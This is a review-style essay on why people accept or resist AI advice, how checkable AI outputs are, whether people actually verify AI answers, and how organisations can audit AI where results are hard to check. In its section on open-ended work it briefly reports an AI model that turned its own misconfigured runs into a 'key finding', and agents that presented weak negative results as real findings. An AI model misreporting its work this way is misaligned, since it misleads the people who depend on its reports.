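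Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found a similar overall effect (d = −0.15) across 287 results from more than 119,000 people. They estimated the effects of 22 variables together, so each estimate controls for the other variables. When people saw AI as more capable than humans, d was 0.48 higher. It was 0.20 lower for tasks involving moral judgment and 0.23 lower for those involving sensitive personal data. A low error rate had no detectable effect, which suggests that people respond more to a comparison with humans than to reliability alone. But Li and colleagues classed the AI as more capable in only 21 of the 287 results, so the capability estimate rests on a small part of the data.

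Their findings also bear indirectly on checkability. Acceptance of AI was 0.36 higher in studies that paid participants extra for performing well. Researchers can usually pay for accuracy only if they can score the answers, so payment is a rough sign that a task has a known answer, though money may also make people think harder. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, payment made no clear difference (−0.16 with it and −0.22 without).

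Li and colleagues draw on a theory of innovation in which people adopt a new technology more readily if they can try it cheaply and observe its benefits. They coded whether using the AI cost anything, but not whether users could observe how well it had worked.

Resistance has weakened over time. The averages from *Descriptive Statistics* were −0.42 for studies published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those published from 2020 to 2023. In the later studies, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans (0.02), but they still felt worse about it (−0.17) and were less inclined to use it (−0.19). Li and colleagues estimate that d has risen by about 0.02 a year, after allowing for the kinds of AI and tasks studied. Tasks such as diagnosis and parole did not become much easier to check in those years, so checkability in that sense can't explain the trend. Better AI might explain it, as might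 people's accumulated experience of its results.

Resistance can differ as much between study methods as between domains. Resistance was about twice as strong when the same participants judged both AI and a human (−0.38) as when separate groups judged each (−0.19). Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance shrinks in more realistic studies, but the separate comparisons for real payments, real behaviour and field settings are all compatible with no difference.

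The meta-analyses also contradict each other. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found by far the strongest resistance to robots (−0.83). Li and colleagues found lower acceptance when studies measured behaviour instead of attitudes, but Zehnle and colleagues found no clear difference. Because their results conflict even on features that are easy to code, comparing a few domains provides weak evidence about a subtler feature such as checkability.

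### Patients who think they are unusual

People may resist medical AI because they expect it to overlook what is unusual about them, a concern Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) call uniqueness neglect. They found that resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the AI would be caring for somebody else, and also when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised. Checkability does not explain either disappearance, because neither change makes a diagnosis easier to check. People may care less about the result when deciding for a stranger, but that would not explain the effect of describing the care as personalised.

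The practical effect of this resistance depends on how well the AI performs. In three of the experiments, people compared a human provider with an alternative on a scale from 1 to 7, where scores above 4 favoured the alternative. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, point out that people favoured the AI whenever it had the better record. For skin cancer screening, the average score was 4.64 when the AI was slightly more accurate and 5.97 when it was much more accurate.

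Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, reply that they never claimed people always reject AI. People still found a more accurate provider less attractive if it was an AI than if it was a human with the same advantage in accuracy. In a further experiment, people chose between providers with accuracy rates of 81% to 87% and prices of $20 to $60. Whether the provider was human affected their choices most, followed closely by accuracy, while price mattered much less. The two sides therefore agree that a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh the preference for a human.

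Much of the effect of uniqueness could come from doubts about the AI's capability. An accuracy rate describes the average patient, and people who think they are unusual may believe the AI would be less accurate for them. They can't check this belief against the published rate, however many patients it covers. So personal fit and checkability are linked in medicine, where a good record convinces only patients who think it applies to them. Researchers could separate the two by telling participants how accurate the AI is for patients who share their age, history and symptoms.

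### Moral decisions with known outcomes

Moral decisions, such as whether to grant parole, are hard to check in several senses. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked 240 people how acceptable it was for a computer or a committee to decide on parole. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 1.80 for the computer and 3.42 for the committee.

People objected to a computer making a decision even when they knew the decision had turned out well. In one scenario, a car accident might leave a child paralysed. An operation could cure him but had a 5% chance of killing him. Participants read that either a computer or a doctor had decided to operate and that the child had recovered completely. They still rated the computer's role as less acceptable (2.71) than the doctor's (3.43). In a scenario about a drone strike, success made people more accepting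 of both the computer and the officer, by amounts that did not clearly differ.

These experiments varied who decided and, for the drone, how well things turned out, but every participant learned the outcome. They show that people still object to a machine making the decision when they know the outcome was good. A defender of the demonstrability account could reply that the child's recovery doesn't prove the decision was right, since a reckless gamble can also succeed.

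Bigman and Gray attribute the objection to a belief that machines lack a full mind. Participants in the parole study rated the computer as less able than the committee to think and plan, and as almost unable to feel. These ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap, but not all. Thinking and planning are arguably capabilities, but people may want a judge who can feel even if feeling does not improve the judgments.

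The clearest evidence about capability comes from a version of the surgery scenario in which 201 people chose between the doctor and the computer. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% did. Capability evidently matters a great deal, although most people preferred the doctor when the rates were equal. The effect depended on seeing the two rates together. When separate groups each rated only one decision-maker, neither the doctor nor the computer was detectably more acceptable with a 95% success rate than with 75%, even though everyone knew that doctors averaged 75%.

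### When a mistake would be serious

Serious consequences could explain the resistance in medicine and law without any special role for morality. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, 2023) asked 143 students in Germany to imagine running a business that provided one of six services. Each student chose whether an algorithm or human experts would do the work, knowing that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. The student earned €4 if the work succeeded.

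About 51% chose the algorithm for the three services with serious consequences (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal cases). About 71% chose it for matchmaking, selecting recipes and forecasting the weather. The researchers had expected higher stakes to make people more careful and therefore more likely to choose the algorithm.

The students in the experiment determined the outcome by drawing from a pack of playing cards, with seven winning cards out of ten for the algorithm and six for the experts. The actual payment, the chance of winning and the feedback were therefore the same for every service. Only the imagined task differed, so a difference in what the students could check cannot explain the experiment's result. They may still have carried over habits from ordinary life, in which people soon discover that a meal was bland or a forecast was wrong but can rarely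 tell whether someone misread a scan.

Filiz and colleagues looked for other explanations by comparing all ten ways of dividing the six services into two groups of three. Only the division by seriousness gave a clear difference. But none of the ten divided the services by outcome feedback, which would put four in one group and two in the other. Customers can judge driving, matchmaking, recipes and weather forecasts for themselves but would struggle with scans and criminal cases. Anyone with the original data could compare these two groups. Driving would be especially informative because its consequences are serious and its results are easy to see.

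Capability might still have mattered. Weather forecasters already rely on computers, and the students may not have fully believed that an algorithm was only as good at forecasting as it was at driving. Some evidence suggests that they chose the algorithm more often for services that businesses have already automated. The larger datasets only modestly support the severity explanation. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, resistance was somewhat stronger for high-stakes tasks (−0.28) than for low-stakes ones (−0.17), but the difference could be due to chance.

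### Keeping the final say

Algorithms often replace a person's own decision, so people who reject them may be defending their control over it. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) tested this by asking people to choose between a human expert and an algorithm. Each adviser either made the decision or left the final say to the participant. The study separately varied the result each adviser promised: a return of 3% or 21% for an investment, and an accuracy of 75% or 95% for a romantic match.

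For investments, the promised return mattered far more than control, meaning whether people kept the final say. In a version with real money, control had no detectable effect. For dating, control mattered more than accuracy. On a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average preference was 5.55 when only the algorithm left people the final say and 2.22 when only the human did. When both advisers offered the same control, people slightly preferred the human.

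Schaap and colleagues chose dating partly because what counts as a good result is less clear there. Their findings suggest that people insist on control where success is hard to define and give it up where they can measure it in money. The comparison is imprecise, though, because a rise in accuracy from 75% to 95% may simply be less attractive than a rise in profit from 3% to 21%.

A final say also gives people a chance to check, because someone who can refuse a suggested date can first decide whether it seems sensible. The experiments therefore varied control and the chance to check before acting at the same time. Researchers could separate the two by showing some people a match they can't refuse and letting others refuse a match before seeing who it is. Perceived capability is a less likely explanation here, because participants knew how well each adviser was supposed to perform, but some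 may have believed they would catch an adviser's mistakes.

The meta-analyses support a role for control. Zehnle and colleagues found that resistance almost disappeared when the AI had limited autonomy (−0.05, compared with −0.28 for extensive autonomy). In Li and colleagues' meta-analysis, acceptance was 0.34 lower when AI acted by itself than when it only gave advice. But a human can check an adviser's work, so these findings are ambiguous in the same way as the dating experiment.

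### Why comparing domains is not enough

Parole decisions and sales forecasts differ in all of these ways. Parole is a moral matter, a mistake can ruin a life, the prisoner wants individual consideration, and the board sees outcomes only for the prisoners it releases. A sales forecast has none of these features, and people already believe that computers are good with figures. If people accept an algorithm for sales forecasts but reject one for parole decisions, any or all of these explanations could be right.

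Statistically adjusting for perceived capability can help, but it doesn't show where that perception came from. Suppose that d is 0.30 higher for tasks that are easy to check than for tasks that are hard to check, and that the gap falls to 0.10 between tasks on which AI seems equally capable. Perceived capability would then account for 0.20 of the gap, but two explanations would fit the same figures. People may have come to think well of AI because they saw it succeed on the checkable tasks, in which case checkability was the original cause. Or engineers may have built better AI for those tasks because they had recorded outcomes to work with, and people may have learned of its quality from news reports or advertising.

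### Recoding the existing studies

Researchers could start without a new experiment. Zehnle and colleagues have published their dataset and code online and invite others to add results. Li and colleagues have also made their data available. The outcome in these datasets, d, is suitable because it compares responses to AI with responses to humans, as relative reliance does.

Coders who had not seen the results would rate every task on the separate senses of checkability.

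| What to code | Question for the coder |
|---|---|
| True answer | Is there a fact that would make the output right or wrong? |
| Demonstrability | Could someone who knew the answer show a typical user that it was right? |
| Outcome feedback | Would the user normally learn the result, and how soon? |
| Verification cost | How much time, money or skill would a check before acting require? |
| Partial outcomes | Would the result appear whichever option the user chose? |
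| Irreducible uncertainty | How often would the best possible forecaster be wrong? |
| Feedback in the study | Did the participants themselves learn any outcomes? |

The last question is about the experiment rather than the task. Sales figures eventually become public, but participants who forecast sales in a laboratory may never see them.

A different group of coders should rate capability, personal treatment, moral stakes, severity and control, because one person's general impression of a task could otherwise colour every rating. They should judge capability as people would have seen it when the study took place. The analysis would then estimate

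d = a + b₁ × capability + b₂ × personal treatment + b₃ × moral stakes + b₄ × severity + b₅ × loss of control + c × checkability

with a separate c for each sense of checkability. It should also take account of whether the human was an expert, since that alone shifted the average by 0.27 in the data of Zehnle and colleagues. If c stayed clearly above zero, checkability would predict something that the rivals do not. If it fell to zero only when capability entered the equation, the explanation would have to run through what people believe about AI's abilities, or through something that affects both.

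The number of different tasks limits what such an analysis could find. If each of the 93 contexts that Qin and colleagues identified counted once, researchers would have about an 84% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between checkability and preference for AI, but slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting one of 0.2. If the other ratings explained 80% of the variation in checkability, that overlap would more than double the uncertainty about c, the coefficient on checkability. The most useful tasks to add would therefore be those with unusual combinations of features, such as driving, which has high stakes but is easy to judge, or estimating a painting's age, which has low stakes but is hard for most people to check.

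Comparing studies from different years could help show whether seeing AI's results shapes people's beliefs about its capability. AI has improved at many tasks since 2002, when the earliest study collected by Zehnle and colleagues appeared. If people learn about these improvements by seeing outcomes, resistance to AI should have fallen faster on tasks where users get quick feedback than on equally improved tasks where they do not. If people learn mostly from news reports and advertising, resistance should have fallen at about the same rate on both.

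## Do people check AI answers when they can?

People can accept an AI's answer because it seems easy to check, and then never check it. Checkability then affects how much they rely on AI without protecting them from its mistakes. Researchers have recently begun to record whether people check answers when they can, and how many errors they catch by checking.

### When is a check worth its cost?

Checking an answer before acting on it pays when

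chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose an AI system prepares a company's invoices, and 5% of them contain a mistake that would cost $400. If a careful reading catches 80% of the mistakes, checking each invoice is worth an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $400 = $16. It makes sense to pay a clerk $10 per invoice to do this, but not to pay an accountant $30, since even a check that caught every mistake would be worth only $20.

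Checkers can also reject good answers. If the clerk wrongly rejects 10% of the correct invoices and each rejected invoice costs $50 to redo, these mistakes cost an average of 0.95 × 0.1 × $50 = $4.75 per invoice checked. The value of the check falls to $11.25, barely more than its cost.

Not checking can therefore be sensible, and it becomes more so as AI improves. Leaving aside wrongly rejected invoices, the clerk's check costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 3.1%. If the error rate falls from 5% to 3% and the company drops the check, it saves money overall, but the number of invoices that go out to customers with mistakes rises from one in 100 to three in 100.

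The calculation requires a known error rate. A company that never checks is unlikely to learn it, so an occasional check is worth more than the formula implies. It was worthwhile for the factory inspector to test a few more alarms for the same reason.

People do seem to respond to the chance of an error. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people made less effort of their own when the AI's prediction was confident. But they didn't simply defer to the AI, since they gave its predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident in their own judgment.

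### Explanations that make checking easier

By the early 2020s, many experiments had found that explanations did not stop people from accepting an AI's wrong answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) suggested that this was because checking the explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. In its five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

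The highlighted path did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions on small mazes, which they could easily solve themselves, and it made no detectable difference on medium mazes. On the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but were harder to follow, and helped no more than having no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions.

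In a study with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when each correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. If the AI is wrong on one maze in five, a check that always leads to the right exit is worth 10 cents at the higher bonus and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. At the studies' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, that equals the pay for about 30 seconds of work at the higher bonus and less than one second at the lower.

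These studies directly varied how hard it was to check an answer, which few experiments on algorithm aversion have done, and every maze had a demonstrable answer. They show that easier checking helps people reject bad advice. But they had no human adviser, so they can't show whether it also makes people rely on algorithms more relative to humans.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, proposed more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps someone verify the answer. They equate verification with demonstrability. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that confirms it. The reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. If an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights some cheerful phrases, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer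 may have disliked the film overall.

Under this rule, an AI that is usually wrong can still be useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who identifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that identifies only 10%. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, and otherwise works alone, their accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. A person with 50% accuracy alone would reach 55%.

Fok and Weld tested the rule against 29 comparisons from published studies. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence level. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

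They also point out that explanations can do little to help people verify predictions with a lot of irreducible uncertainty, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend.

### Faster checks that miss more errors

Language models can now write a plausible explanation for almost any answer, so it matters whether these explanations help people catch mistakes. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles, such as where a study took place or what threatened an animal. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, and a third read an explanation written by a language model.

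| What participants could consult | Average time for a correct judgment | Answers judged correctly | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 46 seconds | 86% | About 74% | About 9% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | About 81% | About 16% |
| A language model's explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | About 41% | About 2% |

The last two columns are estimates based on the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

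The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but people who read the model's explanation accepted most of its wrong answers. In the invoice example, a check that caught 40% of mistakes instead of 80% would be worth $8 instead of $16, so it would no longer be worth the clerk's $10. Vasconcelos and colleagues focused on the effort of checking, but a check that takes less effort may also catch fewer mistakes.

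Participants read that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct. In fact, the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes flagged wrong ones anyway. A model told to look for mistakes might have helped more. The problem was also mostly confined to lists and summaries. On simple facts, such as a study's location, accuracy did not detectably differ between the groups.

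The results for retrieved paragraphs are encouraging about how well people check AI answers, but they don't show whether people usually check, because Irons and colleagues excluded participants who repeatedly failed to open the supporting material.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on AI advisers that organisations provide, such as customer-service chatbots. It similarly reports that people rely less on wrong answers when they can see sources or notice inconsistencies, but that explanations alone can make them rely more on both right and wrong answers. General warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects, which makes sense because they give users no reason to check one answer rather than another. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, though few studies have tried it.

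The later evidence mostly supports Fok and Weld, but an explanation that does little to help people verify an answer can still leave them feeling that they have checked it.

### Advice that anyone could see was wrong

People sometimes follow wrong AI advice even when they could easily recognise the mistake. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) gave 1,445 online workers simple image-classification tasks in four studies modelled on research into social conformity. The workers could do the tasks perfectly without help, but a substantial share of them followed an AI's wrong recommendations.

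An earlier version of the research, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, covers three studies with 1,085 people. Workers followed an AI's wrong recommendations on 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks, depending on the study, and did so more often than when identical recommendations came from another source. A conference paper from the same project, *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (2020), found that advice labelled as an AI's was persuasive even compared with advice labelled as a crowd's.

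Checking the algorithm's answers in these tasks took almost no effort and would have caught every error, so it should have been worthwhile however small the loss from an error. Checkability was high in nearly every sense, since each image had a right answer that anyone could see before responding. The results are therefore hard to explain if people accept an algorithm only after confirming that it is right.

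Some of the workers may have looked at the image, seen that the AI was wrong and agreed with it anyway. Liel and Zalmanson found that discomfort at disagreeing with the AI partly accounted for the conformity. They attribute this discomfort to the authority of algorithms in workplaces. Online workers may also suspect that a client who supplies a recommendation wants them to follow it. But it is unclear whether the discomfort caused the conformity, because people who had agreed with the AI might have reported discomfort to make sense of what they had done.

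Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions would have a large effect on real life, which fits both the checking calculation and the maze study with bonuses. But people don't always check when the stakes are high. Blanchard and colleagues cite several courts that have penalised lawyers for filing AI-generated documents with invented citations. A lawyer can easily look up a case, and the penalty for citing one that doesn't exist is severe. These cases show that some professionals skip an easy check, but not how many, because lawyers who do check go unreported.

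### Who opens another website?

The most direct evidence on whether people check comes from browser records. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, three right and three wrong. Participants could use any source, including web search and another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

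Most participants either checked all six of the chatbot's answers or checked none. For every question, 82 participants opened at least one website that was not an AI tool, while 63 never opened one. Participants were not detectably more or less likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong. They were more likely to open an ordinary website when they thought the question was too hard for the chatbot, but this suspicion led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

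Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other sites. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found errors.

Those who never checked were not necessarily careless. A correct answer earned 10 pence and the chatbot was wrong half the time, so a perfect check was worth 5 pence on average, or about 14 seconds' pay at the study's hourly rate of £12.50. Judged by money alone, people who searched on every question probably checked too much. They may have been curious, or felt they owed the researchers an honest effort.

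Opening more ordinary websites did not make participants more accurate either, partly because the researchers chose the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer to each question. Someone who searched for confirmation of that answer could easily find it. One question asked which animals other than primates were first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Yazan and colleagues counted bottlenose dolphins as correct, based on a 2001 study, but many websites name Asian elephants because of a better-known study from 2006. The experiment was therefore a hard test of web searches, and people might catch far more errors on questions whose sources agree.

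People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall. But individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more, so the difference may reflect the kind of people who consult several AIs.

People also agreed with a wrong answer more often when the chatbot was warm and enthusiastic than when it was neutral. The warm tone did not make any answer harder to check and had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere.

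The setting probably encouraged checking. Each page had a web search button, and many people abandoned the survey when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed may have been more diligent than average, or may have felt watched.

### What people say they check

Surveys suggest that checking is common, but people may say they check more often than they do. In *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), 67.3% of 153 chatbot users, most of them students in technical subjects, agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. Unlike Yazan and colleagues, Pyae found no detectable link between trust and checking. The different samples may explain this, but Pyae also measured trust and checking with only one question each, so the survey could have missed a weak link.

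Pyae also asked which kinds of output people always verify. Factual content was named by 68.0%, numbers by 51.6% and creative ideas by 36.6%. People therefore report checking most where a true answer exists. This fits the idea that checkability shapes how people use AI, but they may also check facts and numbers more because mistakes in them matter more to them.

Scientists who write code describe checks that would catch only some errors. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 written accounts from researchers, most of whom used ChatGPT as their main tool in 2025. About 53% said they had run the code, whereas about 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned asking a colleague to review it. A program that uses the wrong formula may still run without crashing, and the researcher often doesn't know in advance what the right result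 looks like.

The respondents' confidence that they could judge the output was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do the task than to the checks they described. It was not reliably related to those checks, so someone who feels sure that a piece of code is right may have tested it no more thoroughly than someone who has doubts.

People can approve an AI system's work without reading it, even when the system requires their approval. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tool that helps write literature reviews and stops at several points for a researcher's approval. After about 15 minutes with it, 22 of 63 participants reported high trust in its summaries and reports without further human checking. Another 19 reported low trust, and the rest were neutral. The participants were only trying out the tool and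 none completed a full review, so their answers may not predict what they would do with a paper that carried their name.

### Do people check AI more than they check people?

People face the same choice about whether to check advice from humans. A patient can look up what a doctor says, and a manager can rework an employee's figures. If people check AI less than they would check a person with the same error rate, easy checking will protect them less from AI's mistakes than from the person's. If they check AI more, they may catch more of its mistakes and come to think worse of it than of an equally fallible colleague.

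There is almost no evidence on whether people check AI advice less than advice from other sources. Liel and Zalmanson compared an AI with another source, but they measured whether workers followed the advice, not whether they checked it. The maze studies, the browser records and the experiment with science articles had no human adviser to compare with the AI. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that researchers have yet to establish whether AI advisers reduce people's scrutiny compared with other sources. All 18 studies in their table measured reliance, but only six examined verification. None varied the subject of the advice, so they cannot show whether people check a medical answer more carefully than a holiday recommendation.

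It is also unclear whether being able to check an AI's answer makes people more willing to accept it without checking. The 63 people who never opened an ordinary website may have felt safe because the page had a search button, or they may have trusted the chatbot enough not to care. Yazan and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations because they gave everyone the button.

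## How should AI be used where nobody can check its results?

People can catch an AI's mistakes when its answers are easy to check, although many never check. Some decisions can't be checked by anyone. A couple who separate on a chatbot's advice, for example, never learn how staying together would have gone. In other cases an expert could find the answer, but it would take days. Organisations that use AI for such work need other evidence of whether it is reliable.

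### Four situations

Sorting uses of AI by whether people accept them and whether anyone can check the results gives four situations.

| | People accept the AI | People resist the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can readily check the results | Drawing simple charts | Driving cars |
| Nobody can readily check the results | Reading museum visitors' emotions | Giving legal advice |

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, now partly automates simple charts because a recent model usually draws an acceptable one on the first attempt. Staff can see at a glance when a chart isn't acceptable.

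In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. This resistance is harmful, but hidden outcomes don't explain it, since anyone can count crashes and more evidence could settle the argument.

Their other example is bans on legal advice from AI. A client whose contract never leads to a dispute can't tell whether the advice was good or was just never tested. If the AI's advice is good, the bans deprive people of it, and no later event reveals the loss. But the difficulty of seeing when advice succeeds is unlikely to be the only reason for the bans, because lawyers also have an interest in keeping out competitors.

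The opposite mistake is to accept an unproven system because nobody can see it fail. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), an essay on AI in museums, reports that many visitors trusted a system's analysis of their emotions more than their own memory of what they felt, although the system's reliability was questionable. No instrument can establish what someone felt in front of a painting, so these visitors dismissed the only evidence they could have used to check the analysis. With another system, which labelled objects in paintings, visitors often missed errors that were visible in the picture or doubted their own interpretation. These are one researcher's observations, and they include no comparison with a human guide.

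### Why acceptance is weak evidence of reliability

Nobody can tell from the outside whether an AI legal adviser that people reject is good, or whether an emotion-reading AI that they accept is bad. Without feedback, people may not be any more likely to accept the better systems.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model that the researchers told which answer to argue for. In the early conversations, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had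 always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues describe the two assistants as equally persuasive.

Suppose a company gives half its staff the reliable assistant and half the other one, and a manager sees an employee accept a piece of advice. If the staff get feedback, the chance that the advice came from the reliable assistant is 67 / (67 + 21), or 76%. If they don't, it is 38 / (38 + 48), or 44%, which is no better than a coin toss. Seeing an employee reject advice without feedback would be just as uninformative, since the chance would be 54%.

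These experiments varied outcome feedback but not the other kinds of checkability. Every question had a correct answer, which the researchers asked participants not to look up. The model's answers were also meant to persuade, so the wrong ones may have sounded more convincing than an assistant's unintended mistakes usually do.

Another reason rejection is a poor guide to a system's quality is that people who object to a machine making moral decisions, or who worry about looking unskilled, will reject a good system as readily as a bad one. Clinicians kept relying on their own judgment for decades after published research had shown that formulas usually did at least as well, so the difficulty of seeing the formulas' success was at most part of the reason they resisted.

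### Checking proofs and open-ended work in 2026

Mathematicians have made a lot of progress in making AI's work checkable. They can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step. de Moura (2026) adds in *Lean* that anyone can export a proof and check it independently. A reader can therefore know that a proof is valid without being able to follow it.

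In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean code, over a sign error.

Lean checks the proof, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a translation that doesn't exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept the false version as a statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

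The mismatch is sometimes harder to spot. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. A formal statement can also be very long. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports having met nobody who claims to have carefully checked all the relevant definitions.

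Even running the check can take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and one blogger needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile it. Checking ordinary papers is quickly getting easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

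No program can check a research plan or a graphic design the way a kernel checks a proof. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the October version of the test, the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that needed judgment. One model ran an experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which someone reading only the report could easily have believed.

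In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they drew conclusions from small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission and rejected it in both cases.

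Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Two papers are little evidence for a trend, and graders may mark a paper down if they know a machine wrote it, but Epoch's results with newer models also suggest a gap. The most impressive evidence of AI's abilities therefore comes largely from tasks with checkable answers, and it may make people too optimistic about other tasks.

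### Known answers and delayed outcomes

An organisation that can't check each of an AI system's results can still gather evidence about the system, starting with cases whose answers are already known. For example, a hospital might try an AI on old scans for which a biopsy has established the diagnosis. But doctors order biopsies mainly for patients who already look ill, so these scans may include few of the borderline cases that the AI will be used on. The answers may also have been in the model's training data, a problem that Kirgis and colleagues avoided by choosing unpublished papers.

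Another option is to record the AI's advice now and score it once the outcome is known. Jones and colleagues list reasons why this often fails. The results of financial, dietary and career advice take a long time to appear. A job application may fail for reasons unrelated to the assistant that helped write it. Historical and political questions may never have a decisive answer.

Delay is also a problem because developers replace AI models so quickly. Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.1 in its October report and Fable 5.2 in its November one. By the time anyone can judge ten years of pension advice, the model that gave it will have been replaced long ago. Early measures of success, such as whether clients are happy after a month, are available in time but may be misleading, just as pain relief can hide a growing addiction.

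### What 300 clean audits can prove

Experts can also examine a random sample of the AI's work thoroughly, even if they can't examine all of it. Suppose they audit 300 outputs and find no errors. If the true error rate is p and the auditors catch a share d of the errors they see, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p × d)³⁰⁰

Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean result, at the usual 95% confidence level. This rate is about 1% divided by d.

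| Share of errors that auditors catch | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| All | 1.0% |
| Half | 2.0% |
| 44% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 9.9% |

The 44% figure comes from *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings, and the experts caught 44% of these errors. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which would be a bigger problem for an audit. At that rate, 300 correct outputs would produce about 30 objections, so a clean result would be practically impossible.

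The organisation could subtract the false alarms it expects, but the answer would be vague. If auditors flagged 36 of the 300 outputs, or 12%, the best estimate of the error rate would be

(0.12 − 0.10) / (0.44 − 0.10) ≈ 6%

With a sample of this size, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 17%. A second, slower review of the flagged cases would help more than a larger sample reviewed hastily.

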